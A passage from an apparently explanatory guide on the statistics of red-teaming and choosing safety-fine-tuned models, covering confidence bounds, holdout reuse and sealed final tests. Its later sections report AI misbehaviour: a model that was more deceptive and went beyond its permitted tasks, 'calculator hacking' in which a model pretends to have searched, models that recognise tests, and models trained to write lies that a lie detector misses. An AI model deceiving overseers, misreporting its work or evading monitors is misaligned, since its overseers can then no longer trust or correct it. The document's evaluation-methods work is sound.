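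**Lowest upper confidence bound.** This rule helps when some candidates have faced more attacks than others. A candidate with no failures in 20 attacks has a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, while D's bound after 600 attacks is about 6.5%. Under this rule, the developer would therefore choose D over the other candidate, which may have no failures only because it has faced so few attacks. When deciding which candidate to test next, the developer should use the lower bounds instead, because a candidate that could still be excellent deserves more testing.

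A developer can **accept any candidate whose failure rate is below a fixed threshold**. If the threshold is 8% in every family, B and D pass, and B is the better choice because it refuses fewer harmless requests. This rule makes sense if safety beyond the threshold is worth less than usefulness. The developer should state the number of tries along with the threshold. A stricter developer might require the upper bound on the rate to be below 8%. In the several-message family, the bounds are about 9% for D and 10% for B, so no candidate would pass. The developer should be willing to accept that outcome. ReSI keeps the existing model when no new one passes its checks, and its searches on all four test models ended that way after one to three successful updates.

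A, B and D can each win under a reasonable rule, so the developer should choose the rule based on who is likely to attack, before seeing the results. For a public chatbot, the worst-family rule is probably the better default if each family has a couple of hundred varied attacks.

### Comparing two candidates on the same attacks

D has one fewer failure than B in the worst family and seven fewer overall, an overall gap of 1.2 percentage points. If B and D had faced separate random sets of attacks, the standard error of that gap would be 1.3 points, so the developer could not tell which one fails less often.

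B and D faced the same attacks, though, so the developer can compare them attack by attack, as with the estimated probabilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend this pairing because it adds precision without further testing.

For B and D, the developer needs to know which attacks each one failed on. Suppose the results are:

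| | D fails | D resists |
|---|---|---|
| **B fails** | 24 | 12 |
| **B resists** | 5 | 559 |

Only the 12 attacks that broke B alone and the 5 that broke D alone help to separate them. Calling these counts b and c, with n attacks in total, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

This gives a standard error of 0.69 points, about half the unpaired figure, so the gap is now 1.7 standard errors. With counts this small, an exact test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses McNemar's exact test. If B and D are equally robust, each of the 17 attacks that broke only one of them was as likely to break B as D. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would then occur 14% of the time, so the developer still can't tell B and D apart.

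The same totals could have led to a different answer. If 28 attacks had broken both candidates, 8 only B and 1 only D, the probability would be 4%. The developer therefore has to save the result of every attack, since the totals don't show how many attacks broke both candidates. If the 12-to-5 pattern continued, the developer could separate the two candidates with 80% reliability by running about 1,600 shared attacks, compared with about 5,900 separate attacks on each.

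Attacks that share a template are not independent, so the developer should treat each template as a cluster when calculating the standard error. Miller does this with groups of related questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as one that treated the questions as independent.

Making more comparisons also produces more false alarms. Twelve candidates form 66 pairs, so even if all were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% false-alarm rate would show about three differences. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends accounting for both the number of comparisons and the pairing of results on the shared evaluation. Many researchers do neither, and *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that only 10% of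 the 40 language-model safety papers it reviewed analysed their attack success rates with statistical methods.

The developer must release one candidate or none, and can choose without a statistically significant difference. The confidence interval is more useful than the significance test. It runs from B being 0.2 points safer than D to 2.5 points less safe, and B's refusal rate on harmless requests is four points lower. The developer can decide whether that gain in usefulness is worth the risk, or pay for another thousand attacks.

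### A real choice between data mixes

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) compared training data mixes that differ in much the same way as A, B, C and D. They took 5,000 attack prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and had Llama-3-8B answer each one 64 times. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The training pool consisted of the 2,388 prompts that drew both harmful and harmless answers, each paired with one of the model's own harmless answers.

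The researchers trained one version on the half of the pool that broke the model most often and another on a random half. In two further versions, they alternated the attacks with an equal number of look-alikes, which are harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. A control version trained only on plain harmless prompts. These were the results on held-out prompts:

| Training data | Attack success | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
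|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half + look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half + look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on attacks alone cut attack success by about three-quarters or more, but the model then refused most look-alikes and about a third of plain harmless requests. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, attack success likewise fell from 20.1% to about 1%, while refusals of look-alikes rose from 14–22% to 90–94% across two test sets. Adding look-alikes to the training data undid part of the increase in refusals but raised attack success by two to six percentage points across the two models.

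Every mixed version has a higher attack success rate than the version without look-alikes, so the table doesn't support Gupta and colleagues' description of the mixed versions as having "strictly" better trade-offs than the others. The best version depends on the limit set for refusals of look-alikes. With no limit, the hardest half is best. With a limit of 50%, the hardest half with look-alikes passes on this test set but fails on the other one, where it refuses 51.2%. With a limit of 40%, the random half with look-alikes is best. With a limit of 20%, even the original model fails.

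The result also depends on the attack set. On WildGuardMix, the random half with look-alikes had an attack success rate of 4.4%, worse than the original model's 3.2%. A developer who tested only on WildJailbreak would have missed this.

Each version also came from a single training run. On the smaller model, training on plain harmless prompts alone reduced attack success from 20.1% to 11.8%. This drop of 8.3 points is more than twice the 3.4-point gap between the two mixed versions of that model. It may be a real side effect of the training or partly luck, and one run per mix isn't enough to tell which.

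### Choosing a recipe and choosing a model

Training the same configuration again with a new random seed produces a different model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the seed. The models did about equally well on random held-out data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. The training data was consistent with several solutions, and the seed helped determine which one the model learned.

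In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small pretrained models, three trained on each of 25 text collections. They gave each model the same safety fine-tuning twice, changing only the order of the examples, and tested all 150 resulting models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

Two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model failed on nearly the same prompts. Their per-prompt failure rates correlated at 0.984 after correction for sampling noise, compared with 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same text. The best of 91 attack templates against one copy was also the best against the other 67% of the time. An attack set that works on one fine-tuning seed should therefore work on another, and paired comparisons between seeds should be precise.

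The models' failure rates varied more. The fine-tuning seed accounted for 19% of the variance in overall failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the text collection for 49%. A single model's rate was typically 3.4 points from the average for its text collection. If the same split applies, the fine-tuning seed alone moves the rate by about 2 points. These models had only a billion parameters and failed far more often than a well-trained chatbot, so the effect on a candidate with a 5% failure rate is probably smaller. But it could be larger with other training data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports a nine-point spread between seeds.

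The number of seeds to run depends on the difference the developer wants to detect. If results vary between seeds with standard deviation s, detecting a difference d between two configurations with 80% reliability takes roughly

15.7 × (s/d)²

seeds for each. With s at 2 points, a four-point difference takes four seeds and a two-point difference takes 16. Some tasks need many more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tunes models to reason in Greek, estimates that its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version and a 3.2-point effect about 40. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points.

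Safety researchers who repeat training runs often use three seeds. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains three models with each method and attacks each one separately. *DACE* (2026) also uses three seeds to compare two training methods. Its main safety differences were at least ten times the spread between seeds, but the differences in compliance with harmless requests were small enough to be noise. Three seeds are enough to detect a large improvement in safety, but often too few to compare how often models refuse harmless requests.

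Repeating all six training runs three times would be expensive. The developer can instead train each configuration with one seed, pick the best two or three, and train each of those with three or four more seeds.

A configuration's mean result across seeds is a better measure than its worst seed when the developer wants to know which recipe works best. The worst seed matters more if the developer will rerun the recipe for every update without repeating the full set of attacks, because any of those runs could turn out badly. The worst result tends to get worse as the number of seeds grows, so the developer should compare configurations with equal numbers of seeds.

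To release a model that has already been trained and tested, the developer should look at that model's own results, while allowing for luck. Let m be the configuration's mean failure rate, s the true standard deviation between seeds, and e the measurement error on one model. The best estimate for a particular seed is

m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (observed rate − m).

Suppose the configuration averages 8% and one seed scores 4%, with a measurement error of 1 point, about right for 600 attacks. If the seeds' true rates differ by 2 points, the estimate for that seed is 4.8%, and choosing it is worthwhile. If they differ by only half a point, the estimate is 7.2%, and most of the seed's apparent advantage was luck.

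### Spending the attack budget in stages

In sequential halving, the developer tests all candidates briefly, drops the worst half, tests the rest more thoroughly, and repeats. This uses effort better than testing every candidate equally, which puts most of the effort into models that the developer will reject.

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, used a version of this method to search more than 2,000 fine-tuned models for the most capable in each of four model families. They gave all surviving models the same questions and cut each family to 100 models after the first round. With an average of 50 questions per model, the selected model's average rank was between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the family. Dividing the questions equally among all models gave average ranks between 17 and 115. The developer should expect a smaller gain, because the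 12 candidates are all reasonably good, while many of the models in that study were clearly poor and easy to reject early.

One schedule for the 12 candidates is to run 100 attacks on each, keep six, run another 100 on each of those, keep three, and run 400 more on each of the last three. That takes 3,000 attacks instead of the 7,200 needed to run 600 on every candidate. The over-refusal and capability checks should come first because they need no attackers, and a hundred harmless requests are enough to eliminate a candidate like C.

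The main risk is dropping the best candidate early. Suppose one candidate fails on 5% of attacks and the other 11 fail on 10%. If the developer halves the field after testing each candidate on 50 independent attacks, they will drop the best one about 9% of the time. With 100 attacks each, the risk falls to about 3%. If the others fail on 6% instead, the developer is much more likely to drop the best candidate, but the failure rate of the one they choose will be only one percentage point higher. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) likewise begins by testing every model on the same items, so that the early estimates can stabilize before it focuses on the stronger models.

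A screening test that leaves out an attack family is more dangerous than a short one. If the test included only role-play and rewriting attacks, A would have 5 failures in 400 attacks, compared with 17 for D and 23 for B. A's weakness to multi-message attacks would appear only after the other configurations had been eliminated. The first round should therefore include some attacks from every family.

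ReSI shows how fragile early results can be. Zheng and colleagues compared three short pilot runs on 50 requests that used H-CoT, an attack on the model's written reasoning. One pilot failed on 8 requests and the other two on 15 each, so the researchers chose the recipe with 8 failures for full training. The fully trained model failed on 13. The cause is unclear because the data mix and the length of training had also changed, but the pilot's original lead would be only 1.7 standard errors in an unpaired test. The fully trained model also failed the check on instruction following. After further reinforcement learning, the researchers chose a checkpoint with 2 failures over a later one with 4.

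ReSI has two safeguards that the developer can copy. It gives one extra trial to a recipe that had a modest pilot result but has much more attack data available, because it may improve with scale. It also shortlists at most one recipe for each combination of attack source and training method. For the 12 candidates, the developer can similarly keep only one stopping point from each training run, so that near-identical models don't fill the final places.

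Staging saves the most on human attackers because they are the most expensive part of the budget. The developer can use the fixed prompts to narrow the 12 candidates to four, then give each of the four 36 of team 1's 144 hours instead of 12. At Redwood's rates, the team could then detect about a 1.5-fold difference in how hard two candidates are to break, rather than only a twofold difference.

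## Repeated use of the validation set, and the final test

Selection bias makes the validation score overstate the winning configuration's true performance. If the developer keeps using the same attacks to improve that configuration, the score becomes even less reliable.

### How far off the winner's score is

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 400 attacks. The expected number of failures per candidate is 20, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The candidate with the fewest failures would therefore have about 20 − 1.87 × 4.4, or 12, on average, for an apparent failure rate of 3%.

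The expected gap between the winner's score and its true rate is roughly

c × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true failure rate, n is the number of attacks, and c depends on the number of equally good candidates. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, so adding candidates widens the gap only slowly. Adding attacks narrows it slowly too, since halving the gap takes four times as many.

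Rare failures make the problem worse. If all 20 candidates have a true failure rate of 1% and each is tested on 200 attacks, each has a 0.99^200, or about 13.4%, chance of showing no failures. If the results are independent, the developer has a 1 − (1 − 0.134)^20, or about 94%, chance of seeing at least one candidate with a perfect score.

Fine-tuned versions of one model aren't independent, because they share many weaknesses. If all 20 failed on exactly the same attacks, the 94% would fall to 13%. In the first example, a correlation of 0.75 between the candidates' scores would halve the gap, and the winner would appear to fail about 4% of the time. The figures for a real set of candidates probably lie between those for independent candidates and those for candidates that all fail on the same attacks.

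Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance in the score used for selection is at least as important as lack of bias. The examples illustrate why, since each of the 20 scores is unbiased on its own and the error appears only when the developer picks the lowest. That error is proportional to the noise in the scores.

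### When each result shapes the next candidate

The formula assumes that the developer fixed the list of candidates before testing any of them. Reusing the attacks makes the results less reliable when each result influences the next candidate, because many small effects of chance can then add up.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the columns that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data. Each column's correlation with the holdout labels was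 small and due to chance, but the analyst had selected columns whose correlations had the same direction in both sets, so combining 500 of them raised the holdout score.

A developer runs the same risk by trying small changes to the data mix one at a time and combining those that lower the validation failure rate. Some of these changes make the model more robust, but others only happen to fix particular prompts in the validation set.

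This can happen even if the developer sees only scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on the public rankings of machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predicted labels and see how well they match a hidden set. The attacker submits sets of random labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 400 submissions and 4,000 hidden labels, the combined labels should score about 57%, but their accuracy on other data stays at 50%. This gap grows with the square root of the number of submissions, much faster than the gap from picking the best of a fixed list.

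### Leakage through people

Safety teams usually see a candidate's scores and also read the conversations in which it failed, then write training data to fix those failures.

Suppose a candidate fails on 20 of 200 validation attacks. The team reads the 20 conversations and notices that in eight of them the user claims to be a nurse. It writes 300 new training examples in which people who say they are nurses ask for lethal doses and the model refuses. None of these examples copies a validation attack. The next candidate resists those eight attacks but still fails on the other 12, so its validation failure rate is 6% instead of 10%.

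Part of that gain is real, because some attackers will claim to be nurses. But the set may have included eight nurse attacks only because one tester liked the trick. If successful nurse attacks make up 1% of the attacks the released model will face, instead of 4%, the true failure rate has fallen from 10% to 9%. The validation attacks have become training data, although a search for copied text would not find them.

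Smaller leaks work the same way. A researcher who remembers that the Zulu attack prompts succeeded may add more refusals in Zulu. Someone may adjust the judge's instructions after seeing which candidate it penalised. Reading failures is still one of the best ways to learn why a model fails, so the team should not ban it, but should use attacks set aside for that purpose.

### The reusable holdout

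Statisticians have designed ways to reuse a holdout set many times without overfitting to it. Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the data. The analyst asks for an average, such as the share of attacks on which a candidate fails, and the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it reports the training average.
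3. Otherwise it reports the holdout average with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst who isn't overfitting learns only that the two averages are close. An analyst who is overfitting learns that they are, but the noise hides the influence of individual examples. This prevented the false 63% result in the random-label experiment. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of times the analyst overfits can grow only with the square of that size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes.

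Thresholdout is a poor fit for rare failures. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four percentage points in their experiment. With that threshold, if a candidate fails on 1% of training attacks and 4% of validation attacks, the algorithm will usually report 1%, and the developer will miss a fourfold difference. A smaller threshold needs far more data. For 20 questions, a budget of one and 95% confidence, the main theorem guarantees answers to within a tolerance τ if the holdout has about 11,000/τ² examples, which is 113 million attacks for a tolerance of one percentage point. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 records, but even 10,000 varied attacks would be a very large set.

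With attack sets, the training and validation averages will differ even when no one has overfitted, because the developer has deliberately kept whole attack families out of training. The budget may therefore run out after a few questions. The developer could instead compare two halves of the validation set, but each half would be noisier.

### The Ladder

The Ladder gives up on estimating every candidate's score and keeps track only of the best so far. Blum and Hardt designed it for competitions:

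1. The first model's error rate, rounded to a multiple of a chosen step, becomes the best score.
2. For each later model, the algorithm computes the error rate on the hidden set.
3. If the new rate beats the best score by more than the step, the algorithm publishes it, rounded in the same way, and it becomes the new best.
4. If not, the algorithm just repeats the old best score.

Someone who submits a thousand slight variations learns nothing from those that don't clearly improve on the best score so far. The error of the published best score therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt bound this error, up to constants, by (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n examples.

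With 20 candidates and 400 attacks, that expression comes to about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take 3 million attacks. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if participants hold several accounts, the number of examples must also grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Six teams submitting candidates separately would be much like six accounts.

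These are worst-case bounds, and a developer could use a much smaller step than they require. But even a step of 1/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 400 attacks, would round both a 1% and a 2% failure rate to zero.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new model with the previous best example by example, and requires an improvement of one standard error. Suppose the best candidate so far failed on 4 of 400 attacks, and a new one has a true failure rate of half that, with its failures on different attacks. The algorithm would register an improvement only if the new candidate failed at most once, which would happen about 40% of the time, so it would miss a halving of the failure rate more often than not. Its significance test also relies on a normal approximation that Blum and Hardt say requires error rates not too close to zero.

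### Why pass-or-fail feedback works better

The guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder concern averages. Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout set, which suits rare failures better. It limits the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers, and its guarantee comes from counting the different sequences of answers the analyst could see.

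Suppose a candidate passes only if it has no failures in n attacks. The developer tests up to five candidates on the same attacks, hears only "fail" each time, and stops at the first pass. A candidate that fails on 1% of attacks has a 0.99^n chance of passing. The developer tests each new candidate only after hearing "fail" for all the earlier ones, so it could have planned all five before the first test. The chance that any candidate with this failure rate passes is therefore at most 5 × 0.99^n. Keeping that below 5% takes 459 attacks, about half again as many as the 299 needed for a single candidate.

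Now suppose the developer learns the exact number of failures, from 1 to 20, after each test. Before the fifth test there are 20^4, or 160,000, possible histories, and each could have led to a different fifth candidate. The same argument then requires about 1,500 attacks. If the developer reads the conversations, the number of possible histories is practically unlimited, so the argument no longer gives a guarantee.

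These figures assume that the attacks are independent draws from a fixed source, so they don't apply to human testers who adapt to each candidate. Still, the calculation is a good reason to tell the people who train the model as little as possible between rounds.

### How bad reuse has been in practice

The theory describes the worst case, and ordinary use can cause much less overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition to predict the quality of photographs. Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, scored 1,785 submissions from 200 teams on 3,600 public test examples and used another 8,400 for the final ranking. If the teams had overfitted to the public examples, their errors would have been lower on those than on the other 8,400. Among the top 50 submissions, errors were slightly higher on the public examples, by an amount that random splitting could explain.

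Recomputing the rankings with the Ladder barely changed them. The ranking at the top was partly arbitrary anyway. Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the submission ranked first publicly with each of the next nine, and only two of the nine differed significantly from it after correction for the number of comparisons.

One suggested reason for the lack of overfitting is that someone who uses the holdout only to check whether the latest attempt clearly beats the previous best is in effect already following the Ladder algorithm.

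This is only one competition, and its conditions differ from a safety team's. A classifier with a 20% error rate on 3,600 test examples has a standard error of 0.7 points, a thirtieth of the rate, whereas a candidate that fails on 5% of 200 attacks has a standard error of 1.5 points, almost a third of its rate. Kaggle's entrants also never saw the correct answers to the test examples, but a safety team that reads the model's failures sees exactly where it went wrong.

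The developer is comparing only 12 candidates, which gives far fewer chances for a lucky score than 1,785 submissions do. The Kaggle result is fair evidence that checking scores alone a few times does little harm, but it provides almost no evidence about a team that reads the failures and trains on what it learns. Such a team seems likely to overfit seriously.

### Rules for the validation set

The developer should fix the **number of looks** in advance. A look is any time someone involved in training learns something about the validation results, even through an offhand remark that the latest candidate did badly on role-play. Retesting an unchanged model also counts, because it gives another chance at a lucky score. AI agents resubmitted unchanged methods in Anthropic's trial of 1,601 training methods.

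Choosing among the 12 candidates requires full scores, and looking at them once is reasonable because all 12 candidates already exist. In later rounds of repair, the testers should report only whether the new model passed or failed.

Using **fresh attacks** in each round is safer but gives less precise estimates. With 1,200 attacks and four rounds, the developer can use 300 new ones each time. At a 5% failure rate, this doubles the standard error from 0.6 points with all 1,200 attacks to 1.3 points. That is usually acceptable in early rounds, when a change in the recipe may make a large difference. The developer also has to test the old model on the new attacks, because a drop from 6% on one set to 4% on another may only mean that the second set was easier.

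Once someone has read a failure, the developer should move the attack from the validation set to the training data. A log of who has read what makes this practical. It also helps to divide the validation attacks at random into an open half, which the team may read, and a closed half, which only the testers see. If a later model fails on 2% of 200 open attacks and 6% of 200 closed ones, the gap is about two standard errors, and the failure rate on the open half is probably too low. The closed half gives the better estimate, and the gap is a rough measure of how much of the apparent progress came from fixing familiar prompts.

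### Setting up the final test

The final test needs attackers who didn't build the validation set, such as team 2. The people who train the model shouldn't see the test prompts, and neither should any AI system that helps them write training data.

Before the test, the developer should write down which model it will test, the attacks or the number of hours attackers will have, the number of tries, the judge, the definition of a failure, the pass mark, and what will happen if the model fails. Otherwise the developer could easily decide afterwards that a borderline output was harmless or that one attack was unrealistic.

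A written record is useful even when everyone acts honestly. Williams and colleagues, who forecast misbehaviour by simulating ordinary use, publicly registered their predictions for GPT-5.4. They improved their method after the model's release and registered new predictions on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The improved method beat a rival in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). They then found a mistake that had made the rival look worse. After they corrected it, their method won in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say the second result shouldn't count as confirmation, even though its p-value is below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

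The pass mark should allow for chance. Suppose the developer chose D, which failed on 29 of 600 validation attacks, and wants to show with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 8%. If the final test also has 600 attacks, the developer can allow at most 36 failures. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 6% about 54% of the time. If the developer would accept a true rate of 6%, the test should be larger, so that a model with that rate is more likely to pass.

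### What zero failures prove

For the most serious failures, the developer may want a final test with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of no failures in n attacks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

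p ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 3,000 attacks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With one failure in n attacks, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n, so reaching the same 0.1% bound would take about 4,700 attacks.

A developer who releases a model only if it has zero failures in the test should expect to reject some models that are safe enough. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would average 1.5 failures in 3,000 attacks and would fail the test 78% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.01% would still fail about a quarter of the time.

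The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it doesn't limit how often a new technique will succeed. The 3,000 attacks also have to be varied. If they come from 30 templates, and all attacks from the same template succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect seen no failures in 30 trials, and up to 10% of similar templates might work. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

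For human attackers, the bound can be calculated from the time spent attacking instead of the number of attacks. If team 2 finds nothing in 144 hours, the bound is 3/144 successes per hour, or about one every 48 hours. This assumes that attackers succeed at a steady rate, but real attackers may improve as they get to know the model.

### Adding a test of ordinary use

As Eshra and colleagues point out, automated attacks reveal where a model fails without giving the probability of those failures under ordinary prompts.

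OpenAI has begun to estimate that probability by simulating a release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attacks in the company's safety review. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge model counts the known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same judge on real conversations to check the forecast.

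They tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted the direction in 7, which is about chance.

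The comparison covers only 13 cases, and the prompts came from older models' failures, which may have put them at a disadvantage. But when most of the harm comes from ordinary users, the developer should give a simulation of ordinary use more weight than an attack success rate.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before predicted the rates about as well overall. The largest miss involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which they may be able to fix.

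Another advantage of simulated conversations is that models find them hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. For traditional tests, the figure was 98.9% or higher. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so the developer should place some of the final attacks inside realistic conversations.

The method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder, because an audit may miss a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. Under that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, their check of about 700,000 real conversations could rule out only kinds more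 common than 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. At a billion conversations a day, a misbehaviour just below that limit would occur more than 28,000 times a day.

### What to do after a fail

If the chosen candidate fails the final test, the developer can decline to release it, but will usually want to know what went wrong. Once someone uses the failures to guide a fix, the final test set has become validation data. The repaired model therefore needs a new final test, with new attacks and preferably new attackers.

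If the first-choice configuration fails the final test, the runner-up needs a new sealed test set. Testing the runner-up on the old set would mean using that set to choose between the two. It is therefore sensible to prepare a second sealed set before running the first test, while no one is in a hurry to release.

Even with a new set for each test, an unsafe model can eventually pass by chance. If it has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the developer keeps repairing it without making it any safer, the chance that it passes at least one of five tests is 23%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each test has to be strict enough that an unsafe model passes only 1% of the time. For a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, that means no failures in about 4,600 attacks instead of 3,000. The developer should also report how many final tests came before the one the model passed.

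OpenAI faced this situation in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release because of internal test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

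Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI let the safety results block the release, as it had said it would after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Neither article gives a numerical pass mark or says whether OpenAI had already used the same tests to guide the model's training, so this may not have been a final test in the strict sense. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate what caused the decline and continue to refine the underlying model. If OpenAI uses the tests the model failed to guide that work, it will need different ones to show that the next version is safe to release.

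## Selecting with a detector compared with training against it

When a detector flags a candidate model, the developer can discard it and train another, or keep training it until the detector no longer flags it. Both approaches end with a model that passes, but in March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that the first is much more likely to produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues its developers' intended aims even when no one is checking.

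### Retraining until a model passes

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, summarises MacDermott's example (CoT is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). A developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which would produce a misaligned model. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it, then tries another idea if the model fails.

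Out of 100 such trainings, 10 produce aligned models and 90 produce misaligned ones. Nine models from each group pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of trainings end in a pass, the developer needs an average of about 5.6 trainings (1/0.18) to get a model that passes. About one developer in seven would need more than ten.

The same calculation works for any test:

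odds after a pass = (odds before the test) × (share of aligned models that pass) / (share of misaligned models that pass).

The likelihood ratio is the ratio of the two shares. Here it is 9, and the odds before the test are 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass are even.

Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. In MacDermott's example, the test is easy to circumvent because every misaligned model that fails has parameters very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. If training makes only this small change in parameters, all 100 models pass, but still only 10 are aligned.

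The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule if the training runs are independent and the error rates are as stated. The 10% figure is a conjecture about gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss. Even if a misaligned model that passes the detector is close by, training won't necessarily end there, because the rest of the loss also affects the parameters and the penalty might make some models aligned.

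The test catches 81 of the 90 misaligned models. If training against the test makes a share g of those 81 aligned and teaches the others to pass, the final chance of alignment is (10 + 81g)%. This reaches 50% when g is 0.49. Training against the test would therefore beat selection if it made more than about half of the caught models aligned, and it would take one training run instead of 5.6.

### Experiments on the conjecture

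Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested the effects of training against a detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They made about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer tells the chief financial officer that nothing unusual has happened.

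The researchers trained a lie detector on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations for 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Truthful answers received a reward of 1, detected lies −1, and undetected lies 2. The researchers then trained models on the resulting preferences.

With reinforcement learning, how often the trained model lied depended on how many lies the detector caught. The model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. If the detector had still caught 57% of the second model's lies after training, the average reward for a lie would have been about 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29, much less than the reward of 1 for a true answer. The model had instead learned to write lies that the detector missed, much as MacDermott's conjecture predicts.

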